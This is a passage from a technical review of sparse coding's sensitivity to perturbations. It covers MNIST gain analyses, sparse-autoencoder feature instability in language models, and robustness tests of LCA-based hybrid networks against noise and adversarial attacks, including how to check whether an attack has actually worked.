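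Overlap between pairs of patterns explains only part of the sensitivity. For the first MNIST digit, the largest overlap between two active patterns was about 0.6, which gives a gain of about 1.6. But all 122 active patterns together had a smallest singular value of 0.158, which gives a gain of 6.33. A single pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to reach that gain.

Three patterns are enough to show this. Suppose the middle one has an overlap of 0.6 with each of the other two, which are perpendicular to each other. Adding the outer patterns and subtracting √2 times the middle one cancels more of the total than combining any two of them can. The smallest singular value is 0.39, so the gain is 2.57, compared with 1.58 for two patterns with an overlap of 0.6.

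The image direction with the highest gain looked like fine-grained noise, and the one with the lowest nonzero gain looked like a blurred copy of the digit. The highest gain was 20 times the lowest nonzero gain. Luther and Seung calculated how much of each kind of perturbation lay along each direction, averaged over their 4,000 samples. Distortions had more of their length along the high-gain directions than swaps, and swaps had more than random noise. This fits the measured order of sensitivity.

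The figure of 6.33 is the worst-case gain for one digit, not the gain of a typical distortion. It matters more for an attacker, who can put the whole perturbation along the direction with the largest gain. The figure holds only as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any pattern in the code on or off.

These singular values also show that the dictionary is far from meeting the restricted isometry condition, which requires a small restricted isometry constant. Compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements, often uses dictionaries designed to meet this condition, but a dictionary learned from images is not designed that way. According to Luther and Seung, some colleagues nevertheless believed that the condition ruled out any problem with sensitivity.

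For the first digit, the largest singular value was about 3.2, or 20 times the smallest. Its square is about 10, so the restricted isometry constant for groups of 122 patterns is at least 9, while the lemma requires a constant below 1. The lemma's proof uses only the lower bound in the restricted isometry condition, but even then it could not guarantee that the code moves by less than 6.33 times the perturbation.

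### Codes of successive video frames

In an earlier experiment, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun tested natural changes in video instead of artificial warps (*Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, 2008). They trained a feedforward network to predict sparse codes in one step. They learned a dictionary of 128 patterns, each 9 by 9 pixels, from photographs and applied it to 784 patches in each of 400 frames of a standard test video. For each patch, they computed both the exact sparse code and the network's prediction.

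They counted how often a code entry changed between negative, zero and positive from one frame to the next. To compare the predicted and exact codes fairly, they set small predicted values to zero until both codes had the same share of nonzero entries, about 4%. Entries changed less often in the predicted codes than in the exact ones.

Both codes used the same dictionary and video, so this supports the idea that exact optimisation makes a code less stable under small natural changes. But the count doesn't measure how far an entry moves, and an entry close to zero can change category after a tiny movement. The researchers also trained the dictionary and the predictor together, which favours patterns whose amounts are easy to predict. The predictor had its own learned weights, unlike a feedforward layer that reuses the dictionary.

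### Effects on classification

Luther and Seung next tested whether the sensitivity makes digits harder to classify. They compared the raw pixels, the sparse codes, the hidden layer of the supervised network, and an untrained network with random weights. The random network had two layers of 7,840 units each and set negative values to zero. It controlled for any benefit that comes merely from passing the image through a nonlinear network.

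The first classifier gave each digit the label of the nearest labelled example. It relies on distances, so it makes more errors if warping a digit slightly moves its representation further than switching to a different digit does. Sparse codes did worse than raw pixels at every number of labelled examples tested, from 1 to 3,000 per class, while the random network did almost exactly as well as the pixels. Raw pixels reached 97.5% accuracy with enough labels, so the classifier itself works well on MNIST.

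Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance helped the sparse codes more than it helped any other representation, but they were still less stable. Since cosine distance ignores vector length, this suggests that sparse codes are unstable partly because their length varies too much.

The second classifier was linear. With more than about ten labels per class, sparse codes gave higher accuracy than raw pixels, but they never did better than the random network. With fewer labels, they did slightly worse than both raw pixels and the random network. Luther and Seung conclude that sparse coding helps a linear classifier by making the classes easier to separate with a flat boundary, which random nonlinear features also do. In their account, the classifier can learn to compensate for the code's instability if it has enough labelled examples.

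The comparison with the random network is not quite fair, because the network's representation has ten times as many entries as the sparse code. A linear classifier usually separates classes more easily when it has more entries, so a random network with 784 outputs would have been a better control. The supervised hidden layer did best in every test, but it had already been trained on the training set's labels, so its results with few labels are not comparable with the others. The nearest-neighbour result is stronger evidence, because the sparse codes did worse there than the pixels they were computed from.

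### Sensitive codes and robust labels

These results seem to conflict with those of Paiton and colleagues, who usually needed larger perturbations to fool a classifier with an LCA layer. Luther and Seung give two reasons why both can be true. First, adversarial perturbations made for a feedforward network resemble noise, and sparse codes are fairly insensitive to noise. Second, Paiton and colleagues reported the robustness of the classifier's output, not of the code.

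The first reason fits the 2018 experiment, in which attacks made for DenseNet moved the deep sparse coding representation only slightly more than noise did. But it does not explain the results of Paiton and colleagues, because they attacked each network using its own gradients, and the perturbations that fooled the LCA networks on MNIST often resembled digits. The example from Weitzner and Giryes also shows that attacks made for a convolutional network do not always act like noise.

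The second reason is more convincing. Suppose two patterns with an overlap of 0.6 represent the same stroke in slightly different positions, and the readout gives both a weight of 1. Moving the image by 0.1 along their difference changes the code by (0.112, −0.112). The code moves 1.58 times as far as the image, but the score stays the same because the two changes cancel. With weights of 1 and −1, the score would change by 0.224.

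A readout can learn equal weights for such patterns only if the labelled examples contain both. That would explain why the linear classifier needed more labels to benefit from sparse codes. But Luther and Seung did not measure how much of the movement lay along the readout's weights, so their experiment does not test this explanation directly.

### Pooling and less overlap

Pooling removes some of the sensitivity by combining the amounts of similar patterns. If a pooling unit adds the two amounts in the example, its value stays the same when the image moves along the difference of the two patterns but still changes when the image moves along their sum. But pooling discards the exact position of the stroke, which is harmful if that position distinguishes two classes.

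*The Sparse Manifold Transform* describes a method for learning which patterns to pool. The method first computes a sparse code, then applies a linear map that gives similar outputs for related inputs, such as neighbouring patches of an image. A constraint on the outputs prevents the map from sending every input to the same point.

In *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022) applied the transform to MNIST using an extreme sparse code with only one active entry, which marked the closest of 65,536 patterns to each patch of 6 by 6 pixels. A tiny change to a patch can switch which entry is active, and the distance between the two codes is then √2 however similar the patterns are. The linear map then reduced each code to 32 numbers that were similar for patches within three pixels of each other. Using these numbers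 averaged over small regions, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 99.3% accuracy.

This shows that a very unstable sparse code can still be the first step of a representation that works well with nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped significantly when they replaced the map with methods that did not keep related patches together, so the grouping contributes to the accuracy. But they did not measure gain, and high accuracy is only indirect evidence that the final representation is more stable.

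The other remedy is to train the dictionary so that its patterns overlap less, as Sulam and colleagues did. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also ties the robustness of sparse codes to a low maximum overlap between patterns. Even when each pair overlaps only slightly, the overlaps among many active patterns can add up to strong cancellation. Luther and Seung expect this remedy to work less well as the dictionary grows.

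Reducing the overlap between patterns also weakens the competition between neurons. If all the patterns are perpendicular, the competition disappears, and the curved response surfaces that Paiton and colleagues consider the source of robustness become flat. Removing all the sensitivity caused by overlap therefore also removes the effect of competition.

### Sparse autoencoders in language models

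Researchers have found similar instability in sparse autoencoders, which they use to study language models. A sparse autoencoder represents one layer's activations with a sparse set of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics or concepts. Its decoder reconstructs the activations from a dictionary, as in sparse coding. But *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that its encoder computes the code in a single forward pass instead of solving an optimisation problem for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the resulting code can differ from the exact sparse code.

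In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a text with a synonym and compared the most active features before and after. Across five combinations of language model and autoencoder, only 66% to 73% of these features stayed the same. Deliberately chosen edits changed more features. The synonyms did not switch on or off any of the features that the researchers had picked in advance, so the instability did not affect all features equally.

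Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. They use "sensitivity" for the share of these new texts that also activate the feature, so in their work a high value is good. Of the 1,347 easy-to-interpret features they examined in an autoencoder with about a million features, 82 were active on at most half of the similar texts. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

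The cause may differ from the one in sparse coding. If an encoder reused the dictionary patterns as its weights, it would have low gain in directions where the patterns cancel, as in the feedforward columns of the table. Real encoders learn their own weights, so they may partly approximate the optimisation and share some of its sensitivity. The language model can also amplify the effect of a text edit before it reaches the autoencoder.

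Later work points to other causes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Paraphrasing a text mostly removed features that had scored just above the cutoff. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time. Training the autoencoder to preserve the ranking near the cutoff raised the share of rarer features that remained after a paraphrase from 46.7% to 55.5%.

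In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that putting adjectives before a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun. They think overlap between dictionary patterns probably doesn't explain the whole effect. An adjective can change what the language model computes about the noun, so some of these changes may be appropriate.

One way to test the role of overlap would be to keep an autoencoder's dictionary and replace its encoder with an iterative solver. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews experiments that make this replacement. With a fixed dictionary, the solvers improved reconstruction but had mixed effects on the features' usefulness. Running the original encoder and the solver on the same edited texts would show whether the solver's exact sparse codes move further than the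 encoder's, as the MNIST analysis predicts for directions in which the active patterns nearly cancel.

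## Sparse coding layers inside convolutional networks under corruption and attack

The sparse coding network that resisted DenseNet's adversarial images in 2018 differed from the convolutional networks in its training data, objective and readout. A hybrid network, in which sparse coding layers replace one or more layers of a standard convolutional network, avoids most of these differences. Researchers train the hybrid and the standard network on the same labelled examples, and can then test both on the same corruptions and kinds of attack.

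### A sparse code in place of a convolution

Like a convolutional layer, a convolutional sparse coding layer has one value for each pattern at each position, but it computes them jointly. Suppose an edge matches a pattern well at one position and almost as well one pixel to the right. A convolution gives two strong responses, but in the sparse code, the neuron with the better match inhibits the other, which may end up at zero.

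The later layers of a hybrid take the code directly as input, whereas the cleaning defences described earlier reconstruct an image from the code and pass it to an ordinary classifier. Teti, Kenyon and colleagues point out in *LCANets* (2022) that attackers in tests of those defences had little or no knowledge of the sparse coding stage. A white-box attack can cover the whole of a hybrid network, because the attacker can follow the gradient from the class scores back through the code to the pixels.

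### One LCA layer at the front

Teti and colleagues replaced the start of ResNet image classifiers with a layer that runs the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). They tested image recognition on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, and action recognition on two collections of short videos, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They compared these networks with ordinary ResNets, adversarially trained ResNets, and VOneResNets, whose first layer imitates neurons in the primary visual cortex but leaves out sparsity and competition.

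The LCA networks were about as accurate as standard ones on clean inputs and significantly more accurate under various image corruptions. On UCF-101 they were also competitive under a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network and observing its outputs. Projected gradient descent with full access to the network was much more damaging, and Teti and colleagues concluded that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks".

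This seems to contradict Paiton and colleagues, whose LCA classifiers usually needed larger perturbations to fool them than conventional ones did. But they expected the advantage to fade in deeper networks and on more complicated images, and these hybrids are deep networks for photographs and video. Luther and Seung's analysis suggests why the layer might even do harm, since an attacker with the gradient can target the few directions in which the code has a high gain. Nobody has tested whether the attacks on these hybrids target those directions.

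On CIFAR-10, Teti and colleagues found that an LCA front layer significantly increased the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under both corruptions and attacks. The comparison is useful because the networks had the same defence and differed only in the front layer. The gain under attack is real only if the attack works as well through an LCA layer as through a convolution, and later experiments show that it does not always.

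### Two LCA layers for spoken words

In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) applied the design to sound and used more than one LCA layer. Their networks classified recordings of the words "yes", "no" and "stop" from numbers that summarise the frequencies in each recording. The plain network had two convolutional layers. One hybrid replaced the first with an LCA layer, and the other replaced both, with a normalisation step between them to make the second layer's input less sparse.

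When the researchers added background noise to the recordings, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 69.2% in the plain network, from 94.0% to 76.0% with one LCA layer, and from 96.2% to 76.8% with two. One LCA layer reduced the loss from 22.8 to 18.0 percentage points, but adding a second did not reduce it further, as the two-layer network lost 19.4. LCA layers barely helped ResNet18, a much larger network, whose accuracy under the same noise was 84.7% without them and 85.3% with several.

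Noise added to the frequency features gave a different result. At the highest noise level, the plain network lost 1.0 percentage point of accuracy, the one-layer hybrid 5.6 and the two-layer hybrid 5.0. The hybrids were therefore more sensitive to the noise, although Dibbo and colleagues call them more robust on this test. They were still more accurate than the plain network because they started from 93.9% and 95.0%, compared with 86.6%. The researchers acknowledge that this gap on clean recordings may be due to short training on few examples.

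They also attacked the features with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent. The budget is the l-infinity limit on the change to the features, so it is not comparable with a limit on changes to pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give about 33%.

| Attack | Network | Clean | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Plain | 86.6 | 43.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
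| Fast gradient sign | One LCA layer | 93.9 | 26.1 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| Fast gradient sign | Two LCA layers | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | Plain | 86.6 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | One LCA layer | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | Two LCA layers | 95.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

The network with one LCA layer was far easier to attack than the plain one. At a budget of 0.01, projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy to 2.8% and the plain network's to 38.2%. The attack appears to have worked properly, because many small steps lowered accuracy more than one large step at every budget. This result agrees with what Teti and colleagues found for images and goes further, since the LCA layer made the network less robust.

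With two LCA layers, accuracy was 58.8% at the smallest attack budget and 56.7% at three times that budget. Dibbo and colleagues take this as evidence that several LCA layers make a network robust, but such a small drop suggests that the attack failed.

### Why a flat curve is suspicious

True worst-case accuracy can only stay level or fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. It could stay level for a while if the surviving examples have large margins, but the table rules out that explanation for the two-layer hybrid. At a budget of 0.016, the single-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 41.8%, while projected gradient descent reduced it only to 58.5%. Projected gradient descent was allowed every perturbation that the single-step method produced. So for at least a sixth of the recordings, a successful perturbation existed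 that the supposedly stronger attack missed.

Sparse coding layers can hide useful gradients from an attacker in several ways, one of which is thresholding. Suppose a neuron has a drive of 0.9 and a threshold of 1. Its activation and gradient are both zero, although raising the drive by 0.2 would switch it on and might change the label. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore learns nothing about that neuron. Dibbo and colleagues set the sparsity penalty λ to 1.00 for these tests to get sparser codes, and a higher threshold leaves more neurons with zero gradient.

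If the whole gradient is zero for some recording, its sign is zero too, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the recording unchanged at any budget. This would produce a plateau like the one in the table, from 41.8% to 41.4%. A nonzero gradient can also be misleading. As neurons switch on and off, the loss may rise and fall many times over a short distance, so an attack that takes small steps gets stuck at a minor peak that one large step would jump over.

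The step size may also have been poorly chosen. An attack that takes ten steps of 0.001 can move at most 0.01, so a larger budget makes no difference. This alone would not explain the results if all three networks were attacked with the same settings, because the plain network's accuracy kept falling as the budget rose to 0.03. But projected gradient descent was slightly weaker than the single-step attack on the plain network too, leaving 2.5% accuracy compared with 1.7%, so it may have used too few steps.

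The black-box test in the same study does not settle the question, because its attack was too weak to reveal a fault in the white-box attack. Dibbo and colleagues trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and transferred attacks from it to the target. At a budget of 0.05, these attacks did no more damage than random noise at the same nominal level, even to the plain, undefended network. The two-layer hybrid kept 90.5% accuracy under attack and 90.0% under noise, and the plain network kept 86.0% under attack and 85.6% under noise.

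### How to tell whether an attack has worked

Several checks could show whether a network is robust or the attack on it failed. Researchers can raise the perturbation budget until the attacker is allowed to turn one word's features into another's. Accuracy should then fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack has failed. They can also count the examples with a zero gradient, add steps and random starting points, or replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve when computing the gradient. Another check is a slower search that uses no gradients. If it beats the white-box attack, the white-box attack isn't working properly.

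Changing the loss can also strengthen an attack. When a network is very confident, the usual loss is almost flat and its gradient can round to zero. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, therefore also uses a loss that divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) found that starting with the usual loss and then switching to this one was almost as effective as AutoAttack's slower method, which targets particular wrong classes.

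Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, show how much such checks can matter for a sparse code. Their defence compares each small patch of a CIFAR-10 image with a dictionary of 500 patterns and keeps the 50 strongest matches. It then drops 95% of these at random and keeps little more than the signs of the rest. A decoder turns the result into an array the size of the image, and a ResNet-32 classifies that array. Unlike LCA, the defence finds its code without optimisation, but the threshold and the selection of matches create similar problems for gradients.

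| Attack, l-infinity limit 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| White-box, with smooth approximations for the steps that have no gradient | 61.3% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network | 57.8% |
| Transfer from a copy whose decoder learned to reconstruct the image | 39.5% |

The white-box attack averaged its gradients over 40 random runs of the defence and still did less damage than either transfer attack. An attacker with full knowledge can also use a transfer attack, so the 61.3% accuracy under the white-box attack cannot be the true worst case. The last attack used the same encoder with a decoder trained for a different purpose, and its gradients were more effective against the defended network than that network's own. Bakiskan and colleagues compared the defence with three adversarially trained versions of the same classifier, which kept between 42.1% and 45.8%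 accuracy. With the transfer attacks included, the defence did slightly worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, whereas the white-box attack alone would have made it look at least 15 percentage points better. On larger photographs, the defence did better than two adversarially trained networks.

*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) tested a sparse coding front end more widely, using white-box attacks under three norms and an attack that searches near the decision boundary. It concludes that the front end can be nearly as robust as adversarial training under l-infinity limits while also resisting l2 and l1 perturbations. The protection from adversarial training against one norm does not always extend to others. The paper's adversarially trained network kept 43.3% accuracy under an l-infinity attack but only 20.0% under an l1 attack.

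### Sparse coding layers that learn from labels

The front layer in *LCANets* learned its patterns without labels, so it differed from a convolutional layer in its training as well as in its competition. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the difference in training in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* by replacing the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 with a sparse coding layer and training the whole network on labels. The layer runs only two steps of a standard solver for the l1 objective, so its output approximates the exact sparse code.

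The hybrid had about as many weights as the ResNet-18 and similar accuracy on clean images (95.2% compared with 95.5% on CIFAR-10, and 69.5% compared with 69.0% on ImageNet). Dai and colleagues then tested it on the types of noise in CIFAR-10-C. They chose noise because the reconstruction error in the objective penalises differences pixel by pixel, which suits noise better than blur or fog.

They also adjusted the sparsity penalty λ after training. Noise is hard to reconstruct from the dictionary, so a noisy image leaves a larger residual. On training images with artificial noise, they found the best λ for each noise level and fitted a straight line to predict that λ from the residual. For the strongest Gaussian noise, this raised λ from 0.1 to 0.94 and accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 23.5% for the ResNet-18. The method needs no labels for the test images, but the type of noise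 must be known in advance.

In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) made λ a learned parameter, with a separate value for each sparse coding layer. They tested networks with one such layer and networks in which every convolution was a sparse coding layer. They adjusted λ after training using 100 unlabelled noisy images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five levels of severity. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light, speckle noise grows with brightness, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels.

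| Network | Gaussian | Shot | Speckle | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 | 51.7 |
| One sparse layer, fixed λ | 50.6 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 54.1 |
| The same, λ adjusted to the noise | 64.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 57.5 |
| One sparse layer, learned λ | 51.6 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 54.3 |
| The same, λ adjusted to the noise | 66.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 | 59.2 |
| All layers sparse, learned λ | 54.0 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
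| The same, λ adjusted to the noise | 68.3 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 60.4 |

Replacing one layer with a sparse coding layer raised accuracy under every kind of noise, by 2 to 6 percentage points. This is good evidence that a sparse coding layer helps against noise, since the training, labels and later layers were the same. Learning λ added little. Under Gaussian noise, the one-layer networks with fixed and learned λ both lost 44.6 points relative to clean images, so the learned-λ network's lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. The gains were smaller on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 22.7% for the ResNet-18 to 25.0% with a fixed λ and 27.2% with learned λ in every layer.

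The much larger gains from adjusting λ are harder to interpret, because the ResNet-18 had no chance to adapt to the noise. Qin and colleagues also adapted the fixed-λ network by updating only the averages and spreads that its normalisation layers use. This method works on ordinary convolutional networks too, so a ResNet-18 adapted this way would be the right control. On the fixed-λ network, it gave 64.9% under Gaussian noise, the same as adjusting λ. In all seven combinations of noise and dataset, the result was within 0.04 points of what Dai and colleagues had reported for adjusting λ. Two different methods would rarely agree that closely, so someone should repeat the measurement.

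Solving the optimisation more exactly also helped. When Dai and colleagues ran eight solver steps instead of two on ImageNet, accuracy under impulse noise rose from 22.0% to 25.7%, while accuracy on clean images rose only from 69.5% to 69.8%. More steps let the patterns compete for longer, so this is some evidence that competition contributes to noise resistance.

The starting point also matters in a version of LCA whose objective has several local minima. *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict a good starting state for LCA and used the result to clean noisy CIFAR-10 images. Three standard classifiers were more accurate on these images than on images cleaned by LCA starting from zero, even though LCA ran for 200 steps from the predicted state and 800 from zero. The study did not compare either method with a classifier that had no cleaning stage.

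### Attacks on the networks trained with labels

Dai and colleagues also attacked both networks on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent, a white-box attack. Under an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 0.01% and the hybrid's to 0.11%. Under an l2 limit of 0.5, the accuracies were 29.5% and 30.0%. The sparse coding layer, which had clearly helped against noise, gave almost no protection against this attack.

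Adjusting λ after the attack raised the hybrid's accuracy to 35.2% under the l-infinity limit and to 62.8% under the l2 limit. But the researchers had computed the perturbations with λ at 0.1, so this was a transfer attack from a slightly different version of the network. An attacker who knew the new λ could compute new perturbations. Dibbo and colleagues similarly object that this defence works only if the defender knows the exact attack beforehand. A fair test would fix λ first, attack the network at that setting and also report its accuracy on clean images, which a high λ can reduce.

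Qin and colleagues tested only noise, so their claim of greatly improved robustness under input perturbations does not extend to adversarial perturbations. Since a fixed λ gave no protection from white-box attacks in nearly the same design, there is little reason to assume that a learned λ would.

### Lateral inhibition without reconstruction

In all these hybrids, neurons inhibit one another to reconstruct the input. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) studies inhibition without reconstruction. It adds a fixed rule with no learned weights to ordinary layers. The rule is loosely based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. For each unit, the rule averages the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. A unit whose own output is low switches on if that average is close to 5/8, and one whose output is high stays on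 if the average is close to 3/8.

This separates local interaction from sparse reconstruction, but the interaction differs from that in LCA. Each unit interacts with the units next to it rather than with those whose patterns overlap its own. These neighbours act in a single step and can excite the unit as well as inhibit it.

In a small convolutional network trained on clean MNIST digits, the rule raised average accuracy under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise from 76.4% to 91.7%, and lowered accuracy on clean digits by about one point. Further tests suggest that the rule helps mainly by making the network ignore the background, which suits MNIST better than photographs. With noise on background pixels, the rule raised accuracy from 67.0% to 96.3%, but when the same number of noisy pixels fell on the digit itself, it lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 60.5%. On a black background the neighbouring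 values average close to zero, so the rule keeps units there switched off even when a few stray pixels are bright. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the gain under noise was below ten points.

Much of the benefit remains without inhibition. Cohen and Gilmore replaced the rule with a blur that mixes a smoothed copy of the layer's input into its output. Depending on its strength, the blur gave 87.2% to 90.9% accuracy under noise and achieved 71% to 95% of the full rule's gain. Blurring also did better than sparse coding in the earlier experiment on cleaning attacked images. Tests of sparse coding layers under noise should therefore include a network with a blurred input, to show how much of the gain comes from smoothing alone.

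In *Filter competition results in more robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gao and Spratling (2025) also attribute robustness to competition, in this case between the filters of a convolutional layer. Such competition is closer to LCA than a position-based rule. Cohen and Gilmore's results cover noise and pasted patches, so they don't show whether inhibition without reconstruction helps against adversarial perturbations.

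### Where adversarial training stands

Adversarially trained networks have steadily become more accurate on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy in 2017. RobustBench, a public benchmark that tests networks with AutoAttack, lists 59.5% for a 2019 network that also learned from unlabelled images. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 75.3%.

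At the same perturbation limit, Dai and colleagues' network kept 0.11% accuracy when the attack matched the network, and Bakiskan and colleagues' defence kept 39.5% under the most effective attack against it. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ in size and training. Projected gradient descent alone is usually a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the choice of attack favours the sparse coding networks. A sparse coding layer alone does not replace adversarial training, and the most promising defence that includes one is to use the two together, as Teti and colleagues did.

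### Accuracy and movement of the code

The results for *LCANets*, *LCANets++* and the networks of Dai, Qin and their colleagues are all accuracies. Accuracy does not measure how far a representation moved, so these results do not show whether the hybrids resist noise because their codes are more stable. They also do not show whether a white-box attack moves the code a long way, or a short way in a direction that the later layers amplify.

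The studies contain some related measurements. The residual that Dai and colleagues used to choose λ grows with noise, but it measures the part of the input that the code leaves out, not the change in the code. Cohen and Gilmore found much smoother activation patterns with their rule. In a fully connected network with ten hidden layers, the share of each pattern's variation at coarse scales rose from 9% to 96%. They also found that separately trained networks developed nearly the same activations. Both results describe how activations are arranged across units or networks, and a smooth pattern can still change a lot when the image does.

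Stability would be simple to measure directly in the design of Dai and colleagues, because the sparse coding layer replaces a single convolution. Researchers could compare the normalised displacement of the two layers' outputs under noise, slight warps and perturbations that maximise the movement. The same comparison at the last hidden layer would show whether the rest of the network preserves or removes any difference in stability.
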